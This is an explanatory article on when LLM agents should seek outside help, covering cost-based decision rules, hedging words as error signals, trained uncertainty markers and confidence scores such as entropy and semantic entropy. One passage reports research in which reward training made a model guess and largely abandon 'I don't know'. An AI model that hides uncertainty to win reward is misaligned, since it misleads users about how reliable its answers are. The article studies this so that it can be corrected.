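# When LLM agents should seek outside help: uncertainty signals and trigger design

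## What is a help trigger, and when is help worth its cost?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. At almost any point, the agent can continue with what it has or first seek outside help, meaning anything it consults beyond its own knowledge and reasoning, such as a search engine, a calculator, a stronger model or a person. A help trigger is the rule or learned policy that determines which it does. Some triggers are a single line of code, such as "search if confidence is below 0.75". Others are part of the model itself, which has learned in training to call tools in some situations and not in others.

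Suppose an employee at a small firm asks an LLM research assistant when a competitor's chief executive took office. The assistant can answer from memory, search the web, or ask a stronger, more expensive model.

The model's memory is the cheapest source because the user pays only for the tokens in the answer (the word fragments by which providers count and bill text). But the model's knowledge stops at some date, and it can state a wrong year as fluently as the right one.

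Anthropic's *Web search tool* documents how its Claude models search the web. The model decides from the prompt whether to search, Anthropic's servers run the query, and the results are added to the model's context, the text it reads before writing. Looking up a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while comparing several companies can take ten or more. Each search costs one cent ($10 per 1,000), plus the ordinary token price for the text it adds. The token charge can easily exceed the search fee. Anthropic's sample response to a question about a birth date uses about 6,000 input tokens, which cost about 1.2 cents at Claude Sonnet 5's input price of $2 per million. The results also stay in the conversation and count as input again on later turns. Output pauses while the search runs, and the results may be outdated, wrong or irrelevant.

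A stronger model can help in two ways. The application can hand over the whole question and use the stronger model's answer, or the weaker model can keep the job and ask for advice. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduced the second arrangement as a product in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the weaker model requests advice, the server sends the advisor the full transcript so far, and the advisor returns a plan or a correction. The reply is usually 400 to 700 tokens long, or 1,400 to 1,800 with the advisor's own reasoning. Anthropic bills all of this at the advisor's rate. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic lists re-read text at $0.20 per million tokens, one-twentieth of the normal price, which implies an input rate of $4 per million. Reading a fresh 20,000-token transcript therefore costs 8 cents, before any charge for the advisor's output. The advisor has no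 tools of its own, so it cannot look up the chief executive's start date. It can only remember or reason better than the weaker model, and the benefit shrinks as the weaker model's ability approaches the advisor's.

People are usually the slowest source of help, but sometimes only they can provide it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 core papers, distinguishes missing knowledge from ambiguity in the request. Missing knowledge calls for retrieval or a better-informed helper, while ambiguity calls for a question to the user. If a colleague asks for "last year's numbers" and might mean the fiscal or the calendar year, no search will settle which one they meant. Asking that colleague for the chief executive's start date, when the agent could look it up, would probably waste their time.

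### Asking too often and asking too rarely

An agent can seek help too often or too rarely. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) gives everyday examples of both from Anthropic's own testing. On a customer-support benchmark, the instruction to "be maximally thorough" led Claude Opus 5 to run dozens of unneeded searches of a knowledge base. A model on a low effort setting, by contrast, may answer from the first search result when the third had better evidence. Unneeded requests for help show up on the bill, but missed ones are harder to notice because the answer looks finished.

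In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that some models searched too little and others too much. They asked seven models to describe 500 people, places and things drawn from real chat logs, and scored each description between 0 and 1. When allowed to choose whether to search, Mistral 3.1 24B never did and scored 0.70, but it would have scored 0.83 if required to search. Llama 3.2 3B chose to search every time and also scored 0.70. If hindsight had been used to choose when it searched, it would have scored 0.83 while searching on only 57% of the items.

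A trigger acts on a signal, such as a hedge (a word or phrase of doubt like "perhaps"), a run of failed attempts, or a confidence score, which is a number meant to estimate how likely the agent's answer or action is to be right. The threshold is the value of the signal at which the trigger fires.

Suppose an agent answers five questions with confidence scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the answers at 0.4 and 0.7 are wrong. A trigger that fires below 0.75 calls for help three times. Two of those calls are for the wrong answers. The third, at 0.6, is a false trigger, which is a call for help on a task the agent would have completed correctly alone.

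Two measures describe how good the scores are. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a signal ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has two wrong answers and three right ones, which makes six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in every pair except one, where the wrong answer has 0.7 and the right one has 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If confidence is well calibrated, about seventy of a hundred answers given with 70% confidence should be right.

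A signal can be well calibrated without ranking questions well, or rank them well without being calibrated. As Lin and colleagues point out, an agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 on every question is perfectly calibrated, yet its score is useless for choosing which questions to look up. Its AUROC is 0.5. Halving all five scores in the example preserves their order, and therefore the AUROC, but a threshold of 0.75 then triggers help on every question. Good ranking is needed to decide which questions should go for help first, and calibration is needed to compute the threshold from costs.

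For longer jobs, the unit is the trajectory, the full sequence of an agent's reasoning, actions and observations on one task. If the assistant writes a market report, its trajectory may include dozens of searches, notes and drafts. The trigger has to act partway through, before the finished report can be judged a success or failure.

### The expected-score rule

Under simple assumptions, a short calculation gives the right threshold. Score a correct answer as 1 point and a wrong one as 0, and let c be the probability that the agent is right alone. Answering alone then earns c points on average. Now let a be the probability that the helper is right, suppose that the helper's answer replaces the agent's, and let k be the cost of asking, in points, payable whether or not the helper turns out to be right. Asking earns a − k on average, so asking pays when

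a − k > c

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the rule, with k split into a fixed fee and a charge for waiting. Lin and colleagues trace the idea to a 1970 result by Chow on classifiers that may decline to answer, and to later work on "learning to defer", in which a system passes a case to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's loss plus the penalty for querying.

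With a helper that is right 85% of the time (a = 0.85) and a cost of k = 0.10, asking earns 0.75 points on average. If the assistant is 60% likely to be right about the chief executive, it should ask, for an average gain of 0.15 points. If it is 80% likely to be right, it should not ask, because asking would lose an average of 0.05 points. The helper is still more accurate in the second case, but its advantage of 0.05 is smaller than the 0.10 cost of asking.

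The threshold of 0.75 depends only on the helper's accuracy and cost. If the cost falls to 0.02, the threshold rises to 0.83, and the assistant should ask even at c = 0.80. If the helper is right only 65% of the time, at the original cost, the threshold falls to 0.55, and the assistant may have few questions with c below that. A single cut-off is therefore unlikely to suit search, an advisor and a human colleague. When several helpers are available, c should be compared with the largest a − k, which need not belong to the most accurate helper. For example, a stronger model with a = 0.92 and k = 0.25 nets 0.67, less than the original helper's 0.75.

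The rule can favor asking even when most calls for help are false triggers. If the assistant is 60% likely to be right on each of ten questions, it would get about six right alone, so about six of the ten calls would be false triggers. Asking on all ten is still correct because it brings 7.5 points after costs, compared with 6 without help. A high share of false triggers is a reason to check the cost of asking, but it doesn't by itself prove that the trigger is bad.

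In practice, k may be the hardest number to pin down because it puts money and delay on the same scale as a correct answer. The birth-date search above cost about 2.2 cents in fees and reading. If a correct answer is worth 22 cents to the firm, k is 0.10. If it is worth $20, k is about 0.001 and the money hardly matters, which leaves delay and the risk of bad information as the main drawbacks. Writing the rule down does not ensure that agents follow it. In a study by You and colleagues, language models often kept asking even when every possible outcome of asking scored below answering alone.

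### Where the rule stops working

The derivation assumes that the helper's answer replaces the agent's, but a search engine or an advisor only supplies text that the agent reads before writing its own answer. In these cases *a* has to stand for the probability that the agent's final answer is right after the help, which depends on the agent as much as on the source. A search that finds the right page nine times in ten is worth little if the assistant then copies the date from the wrong paragraph. Wu and colleagues report an extreme case with a calculator, a very reliable tool. On word problems with very large numbers, Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator on 97% of the problems and solved 2% of them. When the researchers kept only enough of its calls to cover 20% of the problems, its success rate rose to 14%.

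Help can also mislead an agent that would have done well without it. In the experiment with 500 descriptions, the open model GPT-OSS-120B did well from memory on 150 items, but compulsory search moved 48 of these (32%) into a lower score band. Of the 350 items where it had done poorly or only partly well, search moved 154 (44%) into a higher band. Such gains and losses can cancel out in an average. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 with no search and 0.86 with search on every item, but picking the better of the two outcomes for each item would have given 0.94 with searches on 39% of items. No real trigger could reach 0.94, and even as a ceiling it is probably slightly too high, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run and the better of two runs will include some luck. Even so, the gap suggests that search helped on a good number of items and hurt on nearly as many.

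Errors may also cost more than a missing point. Let every wrong answer, whoever supplies it, lose L points. Answering alone now earns c − L(1 − c), asking earns a − L(1 − a) − k, and asking pays when

c < a − k / (1 + L)

If the firm will quote the date in a legal filing and an error loses 4 points, the threshold in the worked example rises from 0.75 to 0.83. An assistant that is 80% sure should now ask, though it should not have before. As the error penalty L grows, the penalty for asking matters less, and the rule approaches a comparison of who is more likely to be right. You and colleagues also treat a lopsided case, in which asking carries no penalty and only the agent's own wrong answers lose x points. The threshold is then (a + x)/(1 + x). With a = 0.80 and x = 1.5, the agent should ask unless it is at least 92% sure, even though its helper is right only 80% of the time. Organizations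 that blame the assistant for its own mistakes but excuse those of its sources may create a similar incentive.

The value of a should be the helper's accuracy on the question at hand. Its average accuracy may be a poor guide to that, because questions that are hard for the assistant are often hard for the helper too. If the assistant is 45% likely to be right about an obscure subsidiary, and the helper's usual 85% drops to 50% on such questions, asking at k = 0.10 earns 0.40. Answering alone earns 0.45, so the assistant should do that despite its low confidence.

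### Risk of failure and value of help

The case of the obscure subsidiary separates two quantities that triggers often run together. The risk of failure is the probability that the agent goes wrong if it continues alone. The value of help is the expected result with help minus the expected result without it, after costs. In symbols, with U for the value of the result and h for everything that has happened so far,

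value of help = E[U | help, h] − E[U | continue alone, h] − k

where E[· | ·] means the average of the first thing given the second. Lin and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the "intervention advantage" and relate it to the value of information, a concept from 1960s decision theory.

Some invented numbers for the research assistant, again with k = 0.10, show how far risk and value can drift apart:

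| Question | Right alone | Right with a search | Risk of failure | Value of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor's current list price | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.50 |
| Competitor's headcount, never published | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Start date of its chief executive | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| Year the Second World War ended | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | −0.11 |

The price and the headcount carry the same risk, but only one is worth a search. No risk threshold gives the right decision on all four questions, because any trigger sensitive enough to fire on the start date will also fire on the headcount. Better calibration would not fix this, because the confidence scores in the table are already perfectly calibrated.

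A confidence threshold works in the basic rule because the value of asking rises in step with the risk, 1 − c. That value, a − k − c, equals the risk minus [(1 − a) + k], which is constant as long as a and k are the same for every question. A threshold on risk is then also a threshold on value. Lin and colleagues state more generally that thresholding risk is optimal only if the advantage of intervening rises and falls with risk. If the helper is better at some questions than at others, a varies, and the value of asking no longer depends on risk alone.

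Wu and colleagues observe that an agent's need limits what a tool can add, so an agent that would have scored 0.95 alone can gain at most 0.05. High confidence, if it is well calibrated, is therefore a good reason not to ask for help. Low confidence shows only that there is room for improvement. Whether a search would help also depends on what it returns and what the agent does with the results. Wu and colleagues found that small classifiers that read a model's internal states were fairly good at estimating whether the model needed help, but unreliable at estimating whether the tool would provide it.

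On long tasks, the value of help also depends on when it comes. Lin and colleagues compare an agent that opens the wrong file with one that sends an email to the wrong recipient. The two errors might be equally probable, but the agent can close the file and try again, while nobody can recall the email. Asking for help just before sending is therefore very useful, but asking a minute later is almost useless. Help can also come too early. Anthropic's developers added a reminder to consult the advisor before an agent's second turn. On workloads where the agent would ordinarily have first asked at turn seven or later, task performance was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with the reminder. Their explanation is that the agent had not yet gathered enough for the advisor to work with, and that the early consultation could displace a better-timed one. Even when a failure is predicted accurately, interrupting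 the agent may not help. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that stepping in mid-task consistently hurt agents that usually succeed, because it turned successes into failures (disruption) more often than failures into successes (recovery).

### From single questions to long tasks

In 2023, work on this problem was mostly about when a model answering a single question should retrieve documents. Adaptive retrieval methods, which Wu and colleagues review, based that decision on the model's uncertainty. In the literature that Lin and colleagues collected, work on agents was nearly absent before 2024, formed a distinct wave in 2025 and grew rapidly in 2026. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how uncertainty went from being a score attached to a finished answer to a signal that guides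 the work in progress. Early methods for tool use drafted an answer and called a tool if uncertainty was high. Later ones train the agent to recognize the limits of its own knowledge, which takes more resources but tends to be more reliable within the training domain. Most methods of both kinds decide only whether to call a tool and don't account for the possibility that the tool is wrong.

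## Do words such as "perhaps" and "wait" show when an agent needs help?

A keyword trigger calls for help when the agent's text contains words that express doubt. If the research assistant writes "I think she took office in 2021, but I'm not sure", a short program can spot "I think" and "not sure", hold the answer back and run a search. The trigger is useful only if agents hedge much more often when they are wrong than when they are right.

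### Building the trigger

To measure hedging, a developer can start with a list of words to count. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses a short list to measure how firmly models judge personal disputes. The list includes uncertainty words such as "seems", "appears", "perhaps" and "possibly", and confidence words such as "clearly" and "definitely". The score is the number of confidence words minus the number of uncertainty words, per 100 words. For example, a 50-word explanation with one confidence word and two uncertainty words scores −2.

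The program then searches the text for these words. It should match whole words, because "may" also occurs inside "mayor". A matcher that ignores capitals will still mistake the month for a hedge in "She took office in May 2021". Negation also causes errors, because "not certain" expresses doubt using a normally confident word, and "there is no doubt" contains "doubt" but expresses none. The developer can list whole phrases and match the longest first, or check the two or three words before each match. Neither method can tell when the doubt is somebody else's, as in "the board said it might replace her".

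The threshold can be the number of hedges or their density. A 3,000-word text with 30 hedges has one per 100 words, while a 20-word answer with a single hedge has five per 100. A count threshold therefore tends to trigger on long texts, and a density threshold on short ones.

Finally, the developer chooses which text to scan. The answer is always available, but only once the agent has finished. Many models also write a long reasoning trace before the answer, and a trigger that scans the trace can interrupt the agent before it commits to an answer. But some models hide their traces. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva could analyze the traces of only three of their four reasoning models, because o3-mini doesn't expose its own.

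Keyword triggers are attractive because they need almost no compute and no access to the model's internals, and anyone can see why one fired. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied five models through a cloud service that returned empty fields instead of word probabilities, so the models' wording was the only sign of uncertainty they had.

### Hedges in finished answers

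Sadi and colleagues asked each model 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one missing a key reference. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Nobody told the models to express doubt. Two human raters judged whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". Replies that only asked for clarification did not count as answers.

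The models hedged 11.1% of their right answers and 24.7% of their wrong ones, so 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. The published AUROC was 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing, on a three-level scale that also separated plain statements from emphatic ones. If hedges are counted only as present or absent, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates, or 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111)/2 = 0.57.

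About 44% of the answers were wrong. In 1,000 such answers, a trigger that fires on any hedge would do the following:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge, so the agent gets help | 110 | 62 | 172 |
| No hedge, so it gets none | 334 | 494 | 828 |
| Total | 444 | 556 | 1,000 |

Nearly two thirds of the calls for help are justified, which sounds respectable. But the trigger misses three errors for every one it catches.

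Under the expected-score rule, this trigger adds little. Suppose a helper earns 0.75 points per question after costs, as in the earlier worked example, and does equally well on hedged and unhedged questions. The agent scores 556 points without help, about 623 if it asks only when its answer is hedged, and 750 if it always asks. It should always ask, because even its unhedged answers are right only 60% of the time. Hedging would change the decision only if the helper earned between 0.36 and 0.60 points per question, which are the accuracies of hedged and unhedged answers.

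If the agent were more accurate, a larger share of the triggers would be false. With the same hedging rates but only 100 errors in 1,000 answers, the trigger would catch 25 errors and fire on 100 correct answers.

Removing the key reference from the questions raised the error rate from 39.1% to 52.0% but hardly changed the wording of the wrong answers. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. They asked for clarification on about a third of the incomplete questions. When they answered instead, only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption about it. A keyword trigger would also fire on many of the clarification requests, such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to", but by then the agent has already asked for help.

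Every model left most of its errors unhedged. The share was lowest for Gemma 4 31B, at 61%, and was 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

These figures are only a rough guide to what a real keyword matcher would do. The raters read each answer in context, so they probably avoided some mistakes a program would make. They also grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, and a longer keyword list that included them would catch more errors but cause more false triggers. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have suppressed some hedges. The models also ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and a reasoning trace would give a matcher far more text to scan.

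### "Perhaps" and "wait" in reasoning traces

Hedges are common in reasoning traces. In *Search-o1*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) counted hedges in traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, on graduate-level science questions, and found that "perhaps" appeared more than 30 times per trace on average. They took this as evidence that the model lacked knowledge it needed, and built a system to supply it.

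The count is weak support for a keyword trigger. It doesn't compare right answers with wrong ones. At 30 uses per trace, a rule that fires on a single "perhaps" would also probably fire on almost every question. Some of the wording reflects ordinary problem-solving. One of the paper's examples of uncertainty begins "Alternatively, HBr could also abstract a hydrogen atom", which a chemist might write while going through the possible reactions.

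In Search-o1, the model decides when to search. Its instructions let it write a search query between two special markers at any point in its reasoning. The system then pauses the model, retrieves documents, has the same model extract what is relevant, and inserts the result into the reasoning. The model can do this several times on one question. The word "perhaps" was part of the motivation for Search-o1, but the system does not count words to trigger a search.

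A word like "wait" might still be useful if it marked the moments when a model was undecided. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) looked for those moments by cutting reasoning traces off after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which the paper calls the commitment boundary, and the answer changed little afterward. Gemma 4 26B often reached this boundary after 13–23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

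A second experiment supported this reading. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning up to the boundary, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs.

Scalena and colleagues then counted sentences with "wait", "but", "check" or "let's" among their first three words. They ignored later words because "wait" in the middle of a sentence rarely signals a change of mind. The rates were similar before and after the boundary, and no word's rate changed consistently across all three models tested. A trigger that fires on "wait" will therefore often fire after the model has settled on its answer.

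Help may still be worthwhile after the model has settled on an answer, because that answer can be wrong. The experiments removed or corrupted reasoning but never gave the model new facts. The researchers also left out tasks with tools and questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Their result rules out "wait" as a reliable sign of indecision on the mathematics and science questions where they counted it, but it doesn't show whether traces with more "waits" end in more errors.

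Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found some evidence that reconsideration is associated with difficulty. They gave personal disputes to reasoning models in three prompt formats and used another model to label which traces rechecked their conclusions. Where the models rechecked in all three formats, their verdicts agreed across formats 38% of the time, compared with 76% where they never rechecked. But the labeling model classified traces by meaning, which a word list can't do. QwQ-32B often used "but wait" as it cycled through alternatives, yet it changed its verdict more often than any other reasoning model in the study.

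### Why a real difference can make a poor trigger

The best evidence that hedges signal errors comes from a study of classroom transcripts. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models label what mathematics teachers were doing, such as restating a student's answer or pressing for reasons, and write a short explanation of each label. They judged the labels for 30,300 explanations right or wrong by comparing them with human experts' labels. Words such as "might" and "could" were more frequent in the explanations of wrong labels (p < 0.001), by a factor of five according to the abstract. "But" and "however" showed no reliable difference.

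A small p-value means that a difference in averages this large would rarely arise by chance, but a trigger has to work on one answer at a time. Suppose hedges appear in 5% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones. With 30,000 answers the p-value would be tiny, but a trigger based on those hedges would miss 95% of the errors and have an AUROC of 0.52. The hedging gap that Sadi and colleagues measured was also statistically significant (p = 0.0002), but hedging had an AUROC of only 0.56.

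Large samples can reveal even smaller differences. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had the same dispute retold in the third person, the models' explanations shifted toward confident wording by 0.082 words per 100, or about one word in 1,200, which is too small for any trigger to use. The shift was also in the wrong direction for a trigger, because the models sounded slightly more confident under the rewording that changed the most verdicts (27%) of any they tried.

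Some of the hedges in the classroom study may not have expressed doubt. One explanation of a wrong label describes a teacher clarifying that a measurement "might not be the whole volume" because the object was floating. Ahtisham and colleagues treat "might" as a sign of uncertainty about the label, but it seems to be part of the lesson about volume.

A classifier trained on the whole vocabulary, up to 3,227 different words, did much better, telling right labels from wrong ones 81% of the time. Many of its most useful words were specific to the task. For the label "restating", for example, "verbatim" pointed to a correct label and "clarify" to a wrong one, since a teacher who clarifies is doing more than repeating. The classifier did less well on Claude 4.5 Sonnet's explanations than on those of GPT-5 and o3. A developer with thousands of checked outputs from one job could probably build a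 similar error detector for that job, but a general list of hedges could not replace it.

### Can models learn to hedge reliably?

A model's hedges could be useful even if it used them in its own way. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 80% sure, a developer could learn to read the word as 80%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such consistent meanings in 13 models on 11 datasets. They told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. To estimate the model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and measured how many did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these estimates over all sentences with a given hedge to get that hedge's value.

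The values carried over fairly well to new questions from the same dataset, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On other datasets the error was 0.12 to 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The values for different hedges were also close together. The order of each model's hedges seemed consistent across datasets, but much of that consistency came from counting "no hedge" as an option. Without it, Qwen3-32B's average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.86 to 0.39.

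Giving "perhaps" more weight than "likely" would therefore help little, and any weights would need refitting for each task. When Liu and Cohan told models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty, the hedges became less distinct in all four models tested. They also measure confidence by agreement between samples, which can be high even when a model is wrong, because it can repeat the same mistake every time.

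Reinforcement learning can make a model less likely to admit that it doesn't know an answer. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and a reward strengthens whatever worked. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after such training for search tasks, with a reward for correct answers only. The prompt told both versions to answer "I don't know" if they couldn't solve the question. Accuracy rose from 41% to 51% after training, but the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 18.75% to 3.65%. The test had only 80 questions, so the number of these answers fell from 15 to about three. The training encouraged guessing because "I don't know" never earned the reward.

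When the researchers added a bonus for "I don't know" on questions where every attempt in a group had failed, a smaller model learned to give up on hard questions. To prevent this, their method, BAPO, mostly withholds the bonus until accuracy stops improving, and then withholds it from questions on which the model is still trying many different answers. The resulting model was more reliable than existing open search agents, with no loss of average accuracy. An explicit "I don't know" is also much easier for a trigger to detect than scattered hedges.

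Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to signal uncertainty earlier by writing a fixed marker, the word "uncertain" in angle brackets, whenever its reasoning seems unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it.

Under these rewards, a model that is right with probability c can expect 3.5c points with the marker and 5c − 2(1 − c) = 7c − 2 without it. The marker gives the higher expected score when c is below 4/7, or about 57%. A developer who wanted more caution could raise that threshold by increasing the penalty for unmarked errors.

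Training made the marker a much better signal of wrong answers. On the development set, Guo and colleagues' system sent 576 of 653 wrong answers (88%) to retrieval, compared with 128 of 848 (15%) before training. About 83% of its triggers were for wrong answers, which implies that roughly 116 were false. The marker also appeared throughout the reasoning, early enough for a search to affect the answer.

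The result also depends on a small classifier, which reads the model's internal states after the model writes the marker and decides whether to retrieve. In a separate comparison, a similar classifier on the untrained model caught 86% of errors without any marker, against 88% for the trained system. The untrained model was wrong more often, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the marker may contribute less than the headline result suggests.

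Guo and colleagues then measured whether retrieval improved the answers, using 500 questions from each of five datasets:

| Method | Questions with retrieval | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 25.9% |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 28.4% |
| Untrained model told to use the marker | 3.5% | 20.5% |
| DRAGIN, an earlier adaptive method | 76.8% | 32.7% |
| Trained marker | 61.4% | 40.9% |

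A version trained to state a numerical confidence after its answer did slightly better, answering 41.6% of questions correctly and retrieving on 48.1%. The marker's trigger rate varied sensibly across datasets, from 34% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to 94% on MuSiQue, where each answer takes several steps. The untrained model almost never used the marker, so a prompt instruction alone is not enough.

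It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better timing, because the comparison does not include the trained model with retrieval always on or always off, and training changed more than the marker. Across six datasets, accuracy without retrieval rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, while the share of responses that ended with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. Among responses with that line, accuracy was about 30% before training and 29% after. Much of the gain without retrieval therefore seems to have come from finishing the answer in the required format, which may also explain some of the advantage in the retrieval test.

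A trained marker also lacks much of the appeal of keyword triggers. Matching one fixed string is trivial, but the developer needs the model's weights, questions with known answers and, in this system, access to internal states while the model runs. Guo and colleagues tested the marker only on factual questions with a single retrieval step. They expect that coding and longer agent tasks may need several markers for different kinds of failure and different tools.

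## How is a confidence score computed and turned into a trigger?

A hedge offers a trigger only a few levels of doubt. A confidence score can take many values, so a developer can make the agent more or less cautious by moving the threshold. The main kinds of score differ in what they measure, what they cost and how much access to the model they need:

| Score | What it measures | Extra cost per answer | Access needed |
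|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or perplexity | How likely the model was to write those exact words | Almost none | Probability of each token written |
| Token entropy | How widely probability spreads over the possible next tokens | Almost none | Probabilities of the alternatives too |
| Agreement among samples | How often repeated answers match | Several more answers | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | How widely repeated answers differ in meaning | Several more answers, plus comparisons between them | Text only, in its simplest form |
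| P(True) | Probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | One short call | Probability of one token |
| Verbalized confidence | The number the model states when asked | A few tokens | Text only |
| Hidden-state probe | What a small classifier finds in the model's internal states | Almost none after training | Internal states and, usually, graded answers |

### Token probabilities and entropy

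Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the research assistant gives the chief executive's start date in three tokens, which had probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.43. Products shrink as answers get longer, so developers usually average the logarithms instead:

mean negative log-likelihood = −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.6 + ln 0.8) / 3 = (0.105 + 0.511 + 0.223) / 3 ≈ 0.28

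perplexity = e^0.28 ≈ 1.32

A model that is certain of every token has a mean negative log-likelihood of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Higher values indicate less certainty. The inverse of the perplexity, here 0.76, can serve as a confidence score.

Averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If the assistant writes ten routine tokens at 0.99 and then a year at 0.3, its score is 0.89. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found a large effect of this kind in an open model with 2 billion parameters. The average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.80 over the short answer alone, but 0.64 over the whole output, which included formatting and a longer explanation. A long reasoning trace may also make the score less useful, because the model has often settled on an answer before it writes the final one, so the answer's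 tokens may have high probabilities whether or not it is right.

Entropy takes account of the tokens the model could have written but did not. At one position it is

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. If the model gives 0.6 to "2021" and 0.4 to "2020", H is 0.67. If it gives 0.6 to "2021" and spreads the other 0.4 evenly over 40 tokens, H is 2.15. The token probability is 0.6 in both cases.

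All these scores mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. A model asked for the capital of France might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The capital". If it splits its probability among these openings, each gets a low probability and the entropy is high, although they all lead to the same answer. A trigger based on these scores could therefore start a web search when only the wording is uncertain.

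### Agreement among sampled answers

A developer can estimate confidence without token probabilities by asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counting how often the answers match. If seven of ten answers give 2021, the confidence in 2021 is 0.7. Exact matching works for multiple-choice letters and numbers, but it counts "2021" and "She took over in 2021" as different answers.

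Semantic entropy compares the meanings of sampled answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same cluster if each implied the other. They used a second language model, or a smaller one trained for the purpose, to check for implication, then computed the entropy over the clusters. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a plain formula for the text-only version, in which the probability of a meaning is its share of the samples.

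Suppose the assistant words its ten answers in ten different ways, but seven mean 2021, two mean 2019 and one means 2022. Counted as strings, they have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, which is the maximum for ten samples. Counted by meaning, the entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

If all ten meant 2021, the semantic entropy would be 0, but the entropy over strings would still be 2.30.

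Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. The models, Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, are now old, but the advantage was similar from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of samples. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and each pair needs a check in both directions. The procedure described in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) needs fewer comparisons when answers agree, because it compares each new answer with one member of each existing cluster. If all ten answers have the same meaning, it needs nine comparisons.

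Like any measure of agreement, semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats every time. It can also cluster answers wrongly. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Agents add a further difficulty, as Lin and colleagues note, because two actions are equivalent only if their consequences are. For example, two emails with identical text are different actions if they go to different people.

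### Asking the model about its own answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True). A model answers a question and then judges whether the proposed answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model gives to "True". It became more accurate when the prompt also showed the model several of its other answers to the same question, and it improved with model size up to 52 billion parameters, the largest tested.

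The same researchers trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before answering. This could let an agent decide whether to seek help without first drafting an answer. The estimate also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question, so in principle an agent could compare its P(IK) before and after a search. But the estimates were poorly calibrated on kinds of task not in the training data.

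Verbalized confidence is easier to obtain. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) has the model write its answer and an integer score together, which takes one pass and works with any model that returns text. But models use few of the available numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that scores on a scale of 0 to 100 cluster around a few round values. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, the model stated only eight different values across 10,705 answers, and its scores had an AUROC of 0.57. A trigger cannot separate answers with the same score, so moving the threshold past a popular value changes the decision on a large group of answers. Given the trend that Kadavath and colleagues found, a larger model would probably judge its own answers better than the model in this test did.

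### Reading hidden states

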